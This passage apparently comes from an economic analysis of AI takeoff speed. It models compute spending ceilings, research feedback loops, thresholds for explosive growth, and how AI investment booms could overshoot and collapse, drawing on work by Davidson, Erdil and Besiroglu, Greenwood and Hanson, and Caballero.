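The wage argument also concerns spending on renting compute, while the ceiling applies to spending on buying it. Suppose compute loses 30% of its value each year and its owners need a 10% return. Ignoring electricity and staff, renting a dollar's worth of compute would then cost 40 cents a year, so rent equal to 10% of GWP would support a stock worth 25% of GWP. Keeping that stock constant would take new purchases of 7.5% of GWP a year, and expanding it at 22% a year would take 13%. During a boom, the world could therefore spend more on buying compute than customers spend on using it, if someone were willing to finance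 the difference.

### Earlier investment peaks

Peacetime investment in a single technology has rarely come near 10% of a country's output. The figures here are approximate. Britain had no official GDP statistics in the 1840s, so the railway figure relies on later reconstructions of national income.

| Spending | Peak year | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | about 7% |
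| US telecommunications | 2000 | about 1% |
| US military, Second World War | 1944 | about 40% |
| NASA, including Apollo | 1966 | under 1% |

These are shares of one country's output, so the 0.6% of GWP for AI makes the current boom look smaller than it is. The companies behind it are mostly American, and $770 billion is about 2.4% of US GDP. By that measure, AI has already passed the telecommunications boom and the space program and is about a third of the way to the railways. (Some of the data centers are in other countries, and some of the spending has nothing to do with AI.)

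The railways are the closest precedent, because private investors paid for them in the hope of future profits. But the 7% figure was a peak in one country, and track lasts for decades. Chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, so if the world spent 10% of its output on compute, it would have to keep spending most of that to maintain its existing stock.

World War II shows that a country can redirect far more than 10% of its output when its government is determined to. But the United States did it with high taxes, rationing and controls on what factories could make, and most of the money went to weapons and soldiers' pay instead of assets that would earn a return. If the United States alone paid for compute worth 10% of GWP, it would spend about $12 trillion a year, or some 38% of its GDP, which is almost the wartime share.

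Davidson's draft also uses the war and the space program, but to estimate how fast spending can grow. It finds that US spending on space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, starting from a small base. A program can grow that fast for over a decade and still take less than 1% of output at its peak, so fast growth in AI spending isn't good evidence that it will reach 10% of output.

### The distance left

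A ceiling of 10% of gross world product (GWP) is about 16 times the projected spending for 2026. At 22% a year, spending would take about 12.5 years to grow that much. But GWP grows too, which raises the ceiling in dollars, so in the Full Takeoff Model spending would take 14.5 years to reach it. Spending is currently rising much faster than 22% a year, with the four largest spenders planning to spend about 80% more in 2026 than in 2025.

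| Ceiling, share of GWP | Multiple of 2026 spending | Years at 22% growth | Years at the 2025–26 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 31 | 18.1 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 47 | 20.2 | 6.9 |

Raising the ceiling from 10% to 30% adds less than six years at the slower growth rate and two at the faster one, so uncertainty about the growth rate matters more than the difference between the draft's two figures.

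The starting point is also uncertain. If only half of the $770 billion pays for AI compute, the years in the 20% row apply to a 10% ceiling. Spending by other companies and governments would shorten the time needed to reach each ceiling. The faster pace seems unlikely to last for five years. The hyperscalers or their successors would have to raise about $14 trillion in the final year alone, and chip factories would have to expand far faster than they ever have.

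### When a ceiling slows takeoff

A ceiling affects takeoff speed only if spending reaches it before AI reaches full automation. Davidson reports that in his simulations AGI typically arrives before spending reaches the ceiling, and the ceiling isn't among the seven inputs he found most important.

His starting figures show why. *Takeoff speeds report* cites forecasts that the $20 billion AI chip market would grow 15-fold by 2030, to $300 billion. That would be about 0.24% of GWP if GWP grew from $100 trillion at 3% a year. Even if wake-up came in 2030, the share wouldn't reach 10% until 2050, after the median simulation reaches full automation in 2043. Faster GWP growth wouldn't bring the ceiling closer, because it raises spending and the ceiling equally.

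The lower limit in Bio Anchors has more effect. Davidson expected the largest training run to cost about $4 billion in 2030, in line with Bio Anchors. If that cost then doubled every 2.5 years, it would reach $200 billion in 2044. Davidson compares the two models' predicted dates for transformative or fully capable AI, using three guesses at how much compute it would take with 2020 algorithms.

| Training compute needed | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
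|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 2062 | 2050 |

In the first row, Bio Anchors reaches the target just before its spending growth slows. In the second, effective compute grows at 59% a year instead of 84% for the last six years, which delays the target by a little under two years. This is close to Davidson's estimate that faster growth in training budgets accounts for about two years of the difference between the models, compared with about six for AI speeding up research and the economy. In the third row, the same calculation gives a delay of more than five years.

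Ceilings also matter more when spending grows faster. Suppose takeoff started in 2026 and required 10,000 times as much effective compute, with FLOP per dollar growing at 25% a year and algorithms improving at 31%, without help from AI. If spending grew at 22%, takeoff would last 11.8 years and spending would never reach a ceiling of 10% of world output. If spending kept growing at 80% a year (an instantaneous rate of 59%), takeoff would last 8 years without a ceiling but 11 with the 10% ceiling. Spending would reach that ceiling after about five years, and the remaining growth in effective compute would come mostly from better chips and algorithms. A 10% ceiling therefore removes most of the time saved by faster spending, while a 30% ceiling removes less than a third of it.

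If AI speeds up research enough to make takeoff last five years, as in Davidson's best guess, the ceiling hardly matters even at the faster pace of spending growth, because spending reaches it just as takeoff ends. But if investors kept raising spending by 80% a year and takeoff began only in 2032, compute would already be at its maximum share of GWP, and that share could not rise during takeoff.

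## Reinvestment compared with automated research as a source of speed

A ceiling on spending matters less when AI speeds up research on the chips and algorithms it runs on, because better chips and algorithms raise effective compute without a larger budget. Unlike the revenue-to-compute loop, this research loop doesn't require new customers.

The reinvestment and automated research loops multiply each other's effects because effective compute is the product of spending on compute, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. If reinvestment doubles spending while AI researchers double the other two factors, effective compute rises eightfold. More chips can also run more AI researchers, and better models earn more revenue to reinvest. Davidson's best-guess takeoff shrinks from about 12 years to about 5 when he lets AI do useful work, but that change combines the effects of both loops.

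### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Suppose AI can do every job and technology never improves. Output then comes from machines and AI workers, and people can build more of both. Doubling both doubles output, which doubles the money available for building more, so the economy grows at a constant percentage rate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes this as production in which machines can self-replicate. Without AI workers, extra machines are spread across a limited number of people, so each one adds less output than the last.

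The constant rate could still be very high. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate that the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of building an AI system that does as much work as one person, and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Using chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a brain does, they put c at about $15,000. A saving rate of 20% is then enough, which is normal for Western countries. They also find that a delay of a few years between investing and having the AI workers reduces growth only slightly.

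Better technology raises this constant rate. Ignoring depreciation, growth in their model is proportional to c^(−0.7), so halving the cost of an AI worker raises growth from 30% to about 49% a year, where it stays if the cost falls no further. If FLOP per dollar keeps rising at an instantaneous rate of 25% a year, the cost halves every 2.8 years, and the second halving raises growth to about 79%. Growth is similarly linked to hardware in Robin Hanson's 2001 model, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarize. It rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, roughly the rate at which computing improves.

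Growth accelerates more strongly when the economy also pays for the research. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A × K^β

where K is everything people can accumulate, including AI workers, and A is productivity, which research raises. Let r be the percentage by which A eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if r + β is greater than 1. They use 0.32 for r, an estimate for the US economy. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output directly, and doubling research effort raises A by another 25%, so output rises 2.5-fold. The economy then has more than twice as much to invest, and the next doubling comes sooner. This works with any β above 0.68.

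*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes an even simpler case studied by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. A machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on its current level, and one parameter sets the returns. If returns are decreasing, growth slows toward zero. If they are increasing, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, as in the small model when E is above 1.

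Erdil and Besiroglu use "explosive growth" to mean output growth above 30% a year, while Davidson and colleagues use it to mean growth that keeps accelerating. Steady growth of 35% a year would meet only the first definition.

### An economy with several kinds of research

Davidson and colleagues replace the single parameter with an "innovation network", a set of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better algorithms make AI workers more capable, and those workers can design chips, improve the algorithms further or do research for the rest of the economy. Alongside this technological loop is an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each improvement to take more research than the last.

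Testing this condition requires data on labor's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Using estimates from past research, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of tasks in every sector.

A stripped-down version, which is not the paper's own equation, shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose the effective compute that runs AI workers rises by 1%. The extra AI workers improve algorithms and chips and raise output, and all of this leads to more effective compute. If the total increase is more than 1%, growth accelerates. The condition is

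1.25a + 5.2h + 0.53g + p > 1

where a, h, g and p are the shares of tasks that AI does in algorithm research, hardware research, other research, and production. The first two numbers are the returns to research in the Full Takeoff Model. If AI does a tenth of the tasks in hardware research, 1% more AI workers add 0.1% to research effort and eventually 0.52% to FLOP per dollar. The 0.53 is Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.32 divided by a labor share of 60%, because higher productivity also leads people to build more capital. AI work in production adds p% to output and therefore to the compute budget.

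If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the left side equals about 8 times that share and passes 1 at 12.5%, close to the paper's 13%. Growth rises steeply before that point, reaching 1.4 times its original rate when AI does 4% of tasks, 4.5 times at 10% and about 21 times at 12%. It doubles when AI does about 7% of tasks, compared with 8% in the paper. The simple version probably gives hardware too little weight. It counts automating a hardware research task about five times as much as automating a production task, while Davidson and colleagues find a factor of about ten.

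### Shutting off one loop at a time

Removing terms from the simple condition shows how much each loop contributes.

| Where AI's work feeds back into compute | Share of those tasks AI must do for growth to accelerate |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 12.5% |
| Algorithm and hardware research, with a fixed compute budget | 15.5% |
| Hardware research only | 19% |
| Algorithm research only | 80% |
| Production and other research, with no AI work on chips or algorithms | 65% |
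| Production only | Never (100% gives steady growth) |

Cutting the link from output to compute spending barely raises the threshold, while keeping AI out of chip and algorithm research raises it fivefold. Most of the difference comes from the hardware value of 5.2, which reflects decades of unusually fast progress in chips. If future research were half as productive, the thresholds in the first two rows would rise to 19% and 26%, and reinvestment would matter more.

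The loops also amplify each other. In the simple version, growth is roughly proportional to 1 / (1 − F), where F is the left side of the condition. If the research loop contributes 0.6 to F, it multiplies growth by 2.5 on its own, and if reinvestment contributes 0.3, it multiplies growth by 1.43 on its own. With both loops running, F is 0.9 and growth is ten times as fast as with neither, compared with 3.6 times if the separate effects were simply multiplied.

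In an illustrative simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. The simple condition for a singularity is that the sectors' contributions add up to more than 1. Software research contributes 1.25 and the other sectors 0.34, so software research would be enough by itself. If it contributed only 0.8, it would not be enough, but automating 5% of tasks in the other sectors would raise the total to 1.14.

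An explosion can still be far off after an economy passes the threshold. If the economy's next doubling takes 14 years and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the singularity is 140 years away. Davidson and colleagues likewise say an explosion can take many decades when the feedback loops are only just strong enough to produce one.

The table also omits how long each loop takes. A lab can use a better algorithm in its next training run, while a better chip design helps only after factories make the chips and someone buys them.

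### When people remain the bottleneck

The 13% threshold depends on the assumption that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. Under the formula Davidson and colleagues use, if AI does 13% of tasks, multiplying the number of AI workers by a million raises output sixfold. Suppose instead that the tasks are steps in a 100-day research project, and that people have to do the steps that take up 87 of those days. Even infinitely fast AI only cuts the project to 87 days, so the lab completes 15% more projects.

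Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important. As AI work becomes abundant, each addition to it raises output less, and AI-driven growth trails off. But they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the research example, the lab's output doubles when people's work falls from 87 days to 43.5 and doubles again when it falls to about 22, so AI has to keep removing human steps for output to keep growing.

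Jones (2026) is more cautious in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of the tasks that still need people, which he calls weak links. For example, computers already invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which ones to invert. The earlier work by Aghion, Jones and Jones also includes cases where growth stays limited even when automation is nearly complete.

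This disagreement affects the reinvestment and research loops differently. AI companies could automate most of their own research while much of the economy still depended on human work. The research loop would then speed up years before economic output did.

### Forecasts with a fixed path for compute

Some forecasters therefore leave out the revenue-to-compute loop. In a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, compute and human labor follow preset paths. AI revenue doesn't affect compute in the model, which uses it only as one way to estimate when AI will be able to do all of a lab's coding.

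*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has AI take over coding first and then "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the wider economy, which have longer lead times than software research. If AI can go from automating research to superintelligence within months, a factory that takes two to four years to build would be finished too late to affect the outcome.

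In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate how much automated research could improve AI software. In one of their examples, a lab starts with 30,000 AI researchers that each think 30 times as fast as a person. Better software alone takes it to 30 million researchers that think 120 times as fast as a person and are much more capable. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

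Recent forecasts make the timing argument more pressing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predict that an AI able to replace all of a lab's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. TSMC's additional 3-nanometer fab won't be in volume production until 2028.

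The AI Futures Project's own simulations show when it is safe to ignore factories. In the median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling of AI's speedup to research takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings then take about 13 months if each lasts 0.7 times as long as the last, as in the group's earlier AI 2027 model, but more than eight and a half years if each takes 20% longer. Eight and a half years is long enough to build new fabs at least twice. (The full model is faster than this because compute and coding ability also increase.)

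The authors know about this gap and adjust for it by hand. They write that the other kinds of automation are slower, but that "a year might be enough" for these to make a substantial difference. In December 2025, largely for this reason, Lifland raised his probability that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%. In August 2026, Halstead added random limits on takeoff length to his forecast because he thought faster chip production would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". He also noted that the compute path was eight months old and that he now expected more capital expenditure.

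### Experiments need chips

The main reason to think compute would still limit automated research is that AI researchers have to test their ideas. A lab with a million brilliant AI researchers but few chips for experiments would have a long queue of untested ideas. Adding experiment compute to the AI Futures model delayed its forecast of a superhuman coder by about a year, and modeling slower growth in compute and human labor delayed it by about another year.

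Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this objection to its limit. They forecast AI's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve according to

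dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find (a different β from the one in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation), and λ sets the returns to more experiments. Researchers, human or AI, don't appear in the equation. After a while, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If growth in a lab's total research compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

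The forecast then uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it otherwise would. The more demanding milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows.

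A partial test compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. This supports the link from training compute to ability, but it doesn't test the more controversial claim that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve.

Whitfill and colleagues exclude a software-only explosion by assumption, and in an appendix they sketch a version of their model that includes human researchers. Replacing the human researchers with AI researchers that run on the lab's own compute shows where the two sides disagree. Let w be the weight of AI labor in research and 1 − w the weight of experiments, and let the return to software research be 1.25, as before. The table shows the long-run growth of effective compute.

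| Weight of AI labor (w) | If compute grows 50% a year | If compute grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (experiments only) | 113% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 175% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 300% | 150% |
| 0.8 or more | keeps accelerating | keeps accelerating |

When w is below 0.8, halving the growth of compute halves the rate of progress, however many AI researchers the lab has. Automated research makes each percentage point of compute growth more valuable, so investors' decisions matter more. At 0.8, software progress no longer requires growth in compute, and the argument for a fixed compute path becomes much stronger. Nobody has measured w well enough to say which side of 0.8 real labs are on. w could also change, since labs with abundant AI labor would probably choose research that needs fewer experiments.

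### A speedup that training compute doesn't explain

METR's recent study of Anthropic provides some evidence that AI labor speeds up AI progress. METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many benchmarks. It guessed that about 80% of the current extra speed came from AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

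According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, METR judged that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the acceleration. If so, the model by Whitfill and colleagues is missing something, because it ties progress to compute. But the public version of the study omits the supporting evidence, and the finding concerns training compute, while much of a lab's research compute goes to experiments. The size of the speedup is also uncertain, since METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace under other assumptions about benchmark difficulty.

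### Chips bought before takeoff

Even if AI automates research too quickly for new factories to help, earlier investment determines how many chips a lab has when that happens. Suppose doubling a lab's research compute makes its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. A takeoff that would last 12 months with one million chips would last a little over five months with four million. The lab would have had to order the additional chips years earlier, when AI revenue was much lower.

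Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed in 2023. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that updating his model to reflect this brings its median date for AGI forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A lab can also get more research compute within months by diverting chips from serving customers. If it uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% for research, ending all sales would multiply its research compute by 2.5. By the same rule as before, that would shorten a 12-month takeoff to about seven months. A lab that relied on sales revenue to pay for its chips couldn't do this for long, but a lab funded by investors could continue for as long as they expected it to produce returns.

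## Overinvestment and busts when investors chase returns

Investors can lose confidence in AI within days, but chips and data centers take months or years to deliver. Delays like this cause many investment busts. High returns lead many companies to order new capacity at the same time. Returns stay high while suppliers fill the orders, so companies order even more. When the capacity arrives, returns fall below what investors require and new orders stop, although deliveries from earlier orders continue.

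### A small model of overshooting

Let z be the gap between actual capacity and its sustainable level, the level at which owners earn exactly the return investors require. A shortage makes z negative and a glut makes it positive. If orders respond to the previous period's returns and arrive in the next period, then

z(next) = z(now) − k × z(previous)

Here k is investors' responsiveness multiplied by the fall in returns per unit of capacity. Suppose each extra gigawatt of data centers lowers the yearly return by 2 percentage points, and investors order 0.3 gigawatts for each point of return above what they require. Then k is 0.6. If capacity is 10 gigawatts short, the return is 20 points above what investors require, and they order 6 gigawatts beyond replacements for old equipment.

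The table starts with a shortage of 10 gigawatts that has lasted two periods.

| Period | Gap if k = 0.2 | Gap if k = 0.6 | Gap if k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −8.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −6.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | −4.4 | 4.4 | 10.9 |
| 5 | −3.2 | 3.2 | −2.3 |
| 6 | −2.3 | 0.6 | −14.3 |
| 7 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −11.8 |
| 8 | −1.2 | −1.7 | 4.0 |
| 9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 16.9 |

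With k = 0.2, the shortage gradually disappears. With k = 0.6, investors turn the shortage into a glut, then into a smaller shortage. With k = 1.1, each swing between shortage and glut is larger than the last.

To find the dividing lines, suppose the gap is multiplied by the same number x each period. Then x² = x − k, so

x = (1 ± √(1 − 4k)) / 2

If k is at most 0.25, x is a real number between 0 and 1, and the gap closes without oscillating. Above 0.25, the formula takes the square root of a negative number, so the gap oscillates. Each period multiplies the size of the swings by √k, so they fade if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. A full cycle takes 360° / arccos(1 / (2√k)) periods, or about seven at k = 0.6.

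The delay causes these cycles. If orders responded to current returns, a k of 0.6 would close 60% of the gap each period and never overshoot. The delay also sets the length of the cycle in years, because two periods pass between the returns that prompt an order and its delivery. If those two periods take two years for a data center, the cycle lasts about seven years. If they take three years for a chip factory, it lasts about eleven.

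### Evidence from shipping

Shipping companies face a similar delay. Many of the container ships they ordered during the trade boom of the mid-2000s arrived after the 2008 financial crisis, when there was too little cargo to fill them. Stopford (2010), in *A Year of Decisions in Shipping*, puts total ship orders over five boom years at more than $800 billion. Half of that came in 2007 and 2008, when new ships cost more than ever.

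The best-known study of this pattern, *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015), covers dry bulk ships, which carry cargo such as coal and grain. It finds that when ships earn a lot, used ships are expensive and companies order many new ones, but owners' later returns are low. High earnings attract competitors, whose new ships then drive earnings down. Used ships should therefore be only a little more expensive in a boom, yet their prices swing far more than later earnings justify.

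Greenwood and Hanson explain this with two mistakes. Companies expect strong demand to last longer than it does, and they partly overlook the ships their competitors are ordering. The first mistake can have a large effect. Suppose a ship earns $10 million more than normal this year, and this excess halves each year. At a 10% discount rate, the future excess is worth about $8 million. A company that expects the excess to shrink by only 20% a year would value it at about $27 million.

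The second mistake affects how strongly investors respond to a shortage. In an appendix, Greenwood and Hanson show that the fleet can oscillate if companies overlook enough of their competitors' orders, but never does if companies have correct expectations. Their equations give these results for one illustrative case with a required return of 10%.

| Share of competitors' orders that companies foresee | Share of a shortage they fill each year |
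|---|---|
| All | 25% |
| Half | 36% |
| A tenth | 67% |
| None | 120% |

Only companies in the last row overshoot. Ships arrive a year after the order in this model, so the threshold for overshooting is 100%, compared with 25% in the small model. Companies in the middle rows still overpay because they keep underestimating how fast competitors' new ships will lower earnings. Investors can therefore be disappointed even if total capacity never exceeds its sustainable level.

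Greenwood and Hanson's model reproduces the pattern in their data only when companies both overestimate demand and underestimate competition. The estimates in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* suggest that even modest errors can make prices far too volatile. The two mistakes reinforce each other, since overestimating demand matters more to a company that expects little competition for it.

AI investors may be prone to the same mistakes. If five companies each build enough data centers to serve 30% of the market, together they can serve 150% of it. But AI companies watch one another's announcements closely, and much of their capacity is public knowledge, so they may overlook less of their rivals' investment than shipowners do. Rising chip prices also make orders less responsive to high returns, which lowers k.

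### Busts without foolish investors

A boom can also end in a crash when investors make the best use of what they know. *Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira, 1997) models a company whose dividends are growing, but nobody knows when the growth will stop. While it lasts, the share price includes the value of possible further growth. When growth stops, the share price loses that value at once.

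Suppose dividends grow 10% a year, investors require a return of 5%, and there is a constant 25% yearly chance that growth will end (all continuously compounded). Zeira's formula then gives a share price of 30 times the yearly dividend during the boom and 20 times after it. The price falls by a third on the day growth ends, even though the dividend hasn't fallen. After a seven-year boom, dividends have doubled, so the price after the crash is still a third higher than when the boom began. Zeira cites the American crashes of 1929 and 1987 as cases where prices stayed above their starting level, at least immediately after the crash.

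He applies the idea to companies that keep adding capital until they reach an unknown limit, beyond which more capital produces nothing. They discover the limit only by reaching it and then stop adding capital, so share prices overshoot but capacity doesn't.

*Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (Barbarino and Jovanovic, 2004) also models capacity overshooting the size of the market. Companies must commit to new capacity before they know whether enough customers exist, and the price collapses once there is too much. Until then, investors rationally become more optimistic as the market grows, because if most new markets turn out small and a few turn out huge, one that has already grown large is probably one of the huge ones.

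Barbarino and Jovanovic fit the model to the telecommunications industry from 1971 to 2001, with the crash in 2000. With the value they use for how quickly large markets become rare, a market of at least 100 units has a 5.3% chance of being too small for another 10, compared with 0.6% for a market of at least 1,000 units. In the version published in 2007, they conclude that small, young markets are the most likely to have run-ups and crashes.

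This is less reassuring for AI, because AI capacity grows by multiplying. With the same value, doubling capacity carries a 33% chance of overshooting however large the market already is, so an industry that doubles its capacity every year would face the same risk each year. The telecommunications value may not suit AI, but the same problem arises with any value in the formula.

Barbarino and Jovanovic also find that telecommunications companies expanded too slowly, because each expansion showed everyone how large the market was and companies ignored this benefit to others. On this view, a crash doesn't prove that investors spent too much. However, the model underpredicts growth in the late 1990s, when excessive optimism is most likely to have mattered.

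Another theory explains falling share prices by changes in risk. Caballero credits Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi with showing in 2009 that prices can rise and later fall as investors learn about a technology, even if the technology is real. While few companies use it, investors can spread the risk by holding other shares. If the whole economy adopts it, its failure would hurt almost every investment at once, so investors demand a higher return. Raising the required return from 5% to 7% cuts the value of a constant dividend by 29%. The theory is mainly about share prices, but lower prices would leave companies that sell shares to buy chips with less to spend.

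### Models of an AI bust

Ricardo Caballero's work on AI builds on a theory of "speculative growth" he published in 2006 with Emmanuel Farhi and Mohamad Hammour. In that theory, high share prices encourage investment, investment makes people richer, and their extra saving makes further investment cheaper to finance. In his first paper on AI, from January 2026, Caballero described a similar boom that was rational but fragile. He argued that high valuations last only as long as investors' beliefs remain coordinated, so a loss of confidence could end the boom without any bad news about AI.

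He changed the argument in July. In the revised paper, the boom depends on investors' mistaken belief in an extra return, and it becomes a race between construction and learning. The stock of AI capital has to grow large enough to sustain itself before the belief fades too far. The belief fades according to

x = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

where x₀ is the extra return investors expect at the start, t is time in years and h₀ is how quickly they learn at first. Suppose they initially expect an extra 6 percentage points, and the boom needs them to expect at least 2.5 points for three years. If h₀ is 0.25, they still expect 3.4 points after three years and the boom succeeds. If h₀ is 0.5, they expect only 2.4 points and it fails.

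Caballero proves that if investors learn fast enough, no starting belief can get the economy past the threshold for takeoff. When a boom fails, the price of AI capital drops suddenly and the extra capital gradually wears out. Wages never fall below their starting level, whether or not the boom succeeds, so the owners of capital bear the losses. These results depend on a simple economy in which workers always have jobs and banks cannot fail.

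Wachter and Wachter show how spending could collapse even if investors are right about AI. In their model, the spending boom through 2027 is a correct response to a real jump in productivity. In 2028, companies see a 50% chance of another jump within a year and invest $1,715 billion to prepare for it. If the jump comes, investment reaches $5,758 billion in 2029. If it doesn't, investment falls to $741 billion, just enough to replace old equipment.

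A second disappointment would be worse. If no jump comes in 2030 either and companies stop expecting one soon, the amount of AI capital they want falls from $2,966 billion to about $1,763 billion. Equipment in the model loses 25% of its value a year, so companies could buy nothing for almost two years and still have enough. These figures assume companies can adjust immediately. Wachter and Wachter also present a version in which companies close a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want each year.

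They consider two ways actual investors could be wrong. Managers may have overestimated what AI can do, which would lead to losses, missed debt payments and perhaps bankruptcies. Or each company may be spending to win a market only one of them can win. To test the second possibility, they repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The productivity gain needed to justify each company's spending then ranges from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain the boom, because every company's spending still requires a large gain.

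Other economists predict a bust because they expect AI progress to stall. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, argues that adding more data, chips and money cannot produce general intelligence, and that the data-center bubble will then pop. AI's progress and revenue growth in 2026 count against that argument, but they don't rule out a bust, because in the other models a crash can happen even when the technology works.

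### Which takeoff models can produce a bust

None of the main takeoff models includes the sequence of high returns, delayed deliveries and canceled orders.

| Model | Can AI investment collapse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | No | Spending keeps growing at preset rates after wake-up, whatever AI earns |
| GATE, default version | No | The planner's forecasts are always right |
| GATE with uncertainty | Not from disappointment | The only surprise is that AI can do more than the planner feared |
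| Bio Anchors and the AI Futures Project's model | No | The path of compute is fixed in advance |
| Spending in proportion to revenue or output | Only if revenue or output falls first | Investors have no expectations that could be wrong |
| Small model with investors who look ahead | Yes | Investors who expect a decline can cause one |

Forecasters can still add a slowdown by hand, as Whitfill and colleagues did. The models by Caballero and by Wachter and Wachter can produce a fall in investment, but they don't include how many tasks AI can do, so forecasters can't use them to calculate takeoff speed.

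Omitting busts biases the takeoff models toward faster takeoffs. If there were a 25% chance of a bust that added three years to takeoff, the average takeoff would be nine months longer. The median might hardly change, and most of the effect would be a greater chance of a very slow takeoff.

### What a bust would do to compute

Spending on chips could fall a long way before the total amount of compute shrank. With compute growing 2.6-fold and 30% of it wearing out each year, purchases would have to fall by more than three-quarters before the total stopped growing.

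Suppose chip purchases fell by 57%, the same drop as in Wachter and Wachter's disappointing case, and stayed at that level. The stock of chips would grow 21% in the first year instead of 160%, and would eventually level off at 1.8 times its starting size. With algorithms improving at 30% a year, effective compute would make about 39% as much progress in that first year as without the bust. If companies bought no chips at all, effective compute would stay flat, because better algorithms would only just make up for the chips that wore out. Even with no purchases, effective compute would more than double each year if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, but that pace might not last, since labs need compute for experiments.

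Bankruptcy wouldn't destroy much compute. Creditors would keep a failed company's chips running as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and staff. They might also sell the chips. If they sold at a 70% discount, a lab with $10 billion could buy chips that would have cost $33 billion before the crash. A bust could speed up progress at one well-funded lab while slowing the industry as a whole.

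After an AI bust, cheap chips would help only for a few years. Railway track and optical fiber can last for decades, so the companies that took them over after earlier busts had time to find customers. If AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year, less than a quarter is left after five years, compared with 88% for an asset that loses 2.5% a year. Caballero quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1931 that the investments of the late 1920s had greatly enriched the world, even though some were unwise. An AI bust would leave less behind, mostly buildings, power connections and better algorithms.

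Losing lenders could do more lasting damage than canceled orders. In the small model of the revenue-to-compute loop, if a crash permanently stopped investors from looking a year ahead, effective compute would take 12.6 years to grow 10,000-fold instead of 9.1.

Confidence may also return slowly. *Slow Boom, Sudden Crash* (2005) argues that a busy economy produces plenty of information, so investors notice quickly when conditions worsen. They are slower to notice an improvement during a slump because there is less activity to learn from. The argument fits AI revenue better than AI capabilities, because anyone could still test new models after a crash.

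Canceling chip factories during a bust would prolong the damage, because their capacity would be missing two to four years later, when demand may have recovered. Chip makers' cuts in 2023 and 2024 had this effect on a smaller scale.

### Could rising capability prevent a bust?

The best reason to expect a short bust is that the sustainable level of AI capacity keeps rising. If companies build 40% too much, demand that doubles every year absorbs the excess in about six months, while demand that grows 4% a year takes almost nine years. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, so fast absorption is plausible for AI.

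Better algorithms help too, because they let old chips run more capable AI. If lower prices attract many new uses, each extra data center reduces returns only slightly, which keeps k small. The short life of chips also helps investors after a mistake, because a glut shrinks quickly once they stop buying.

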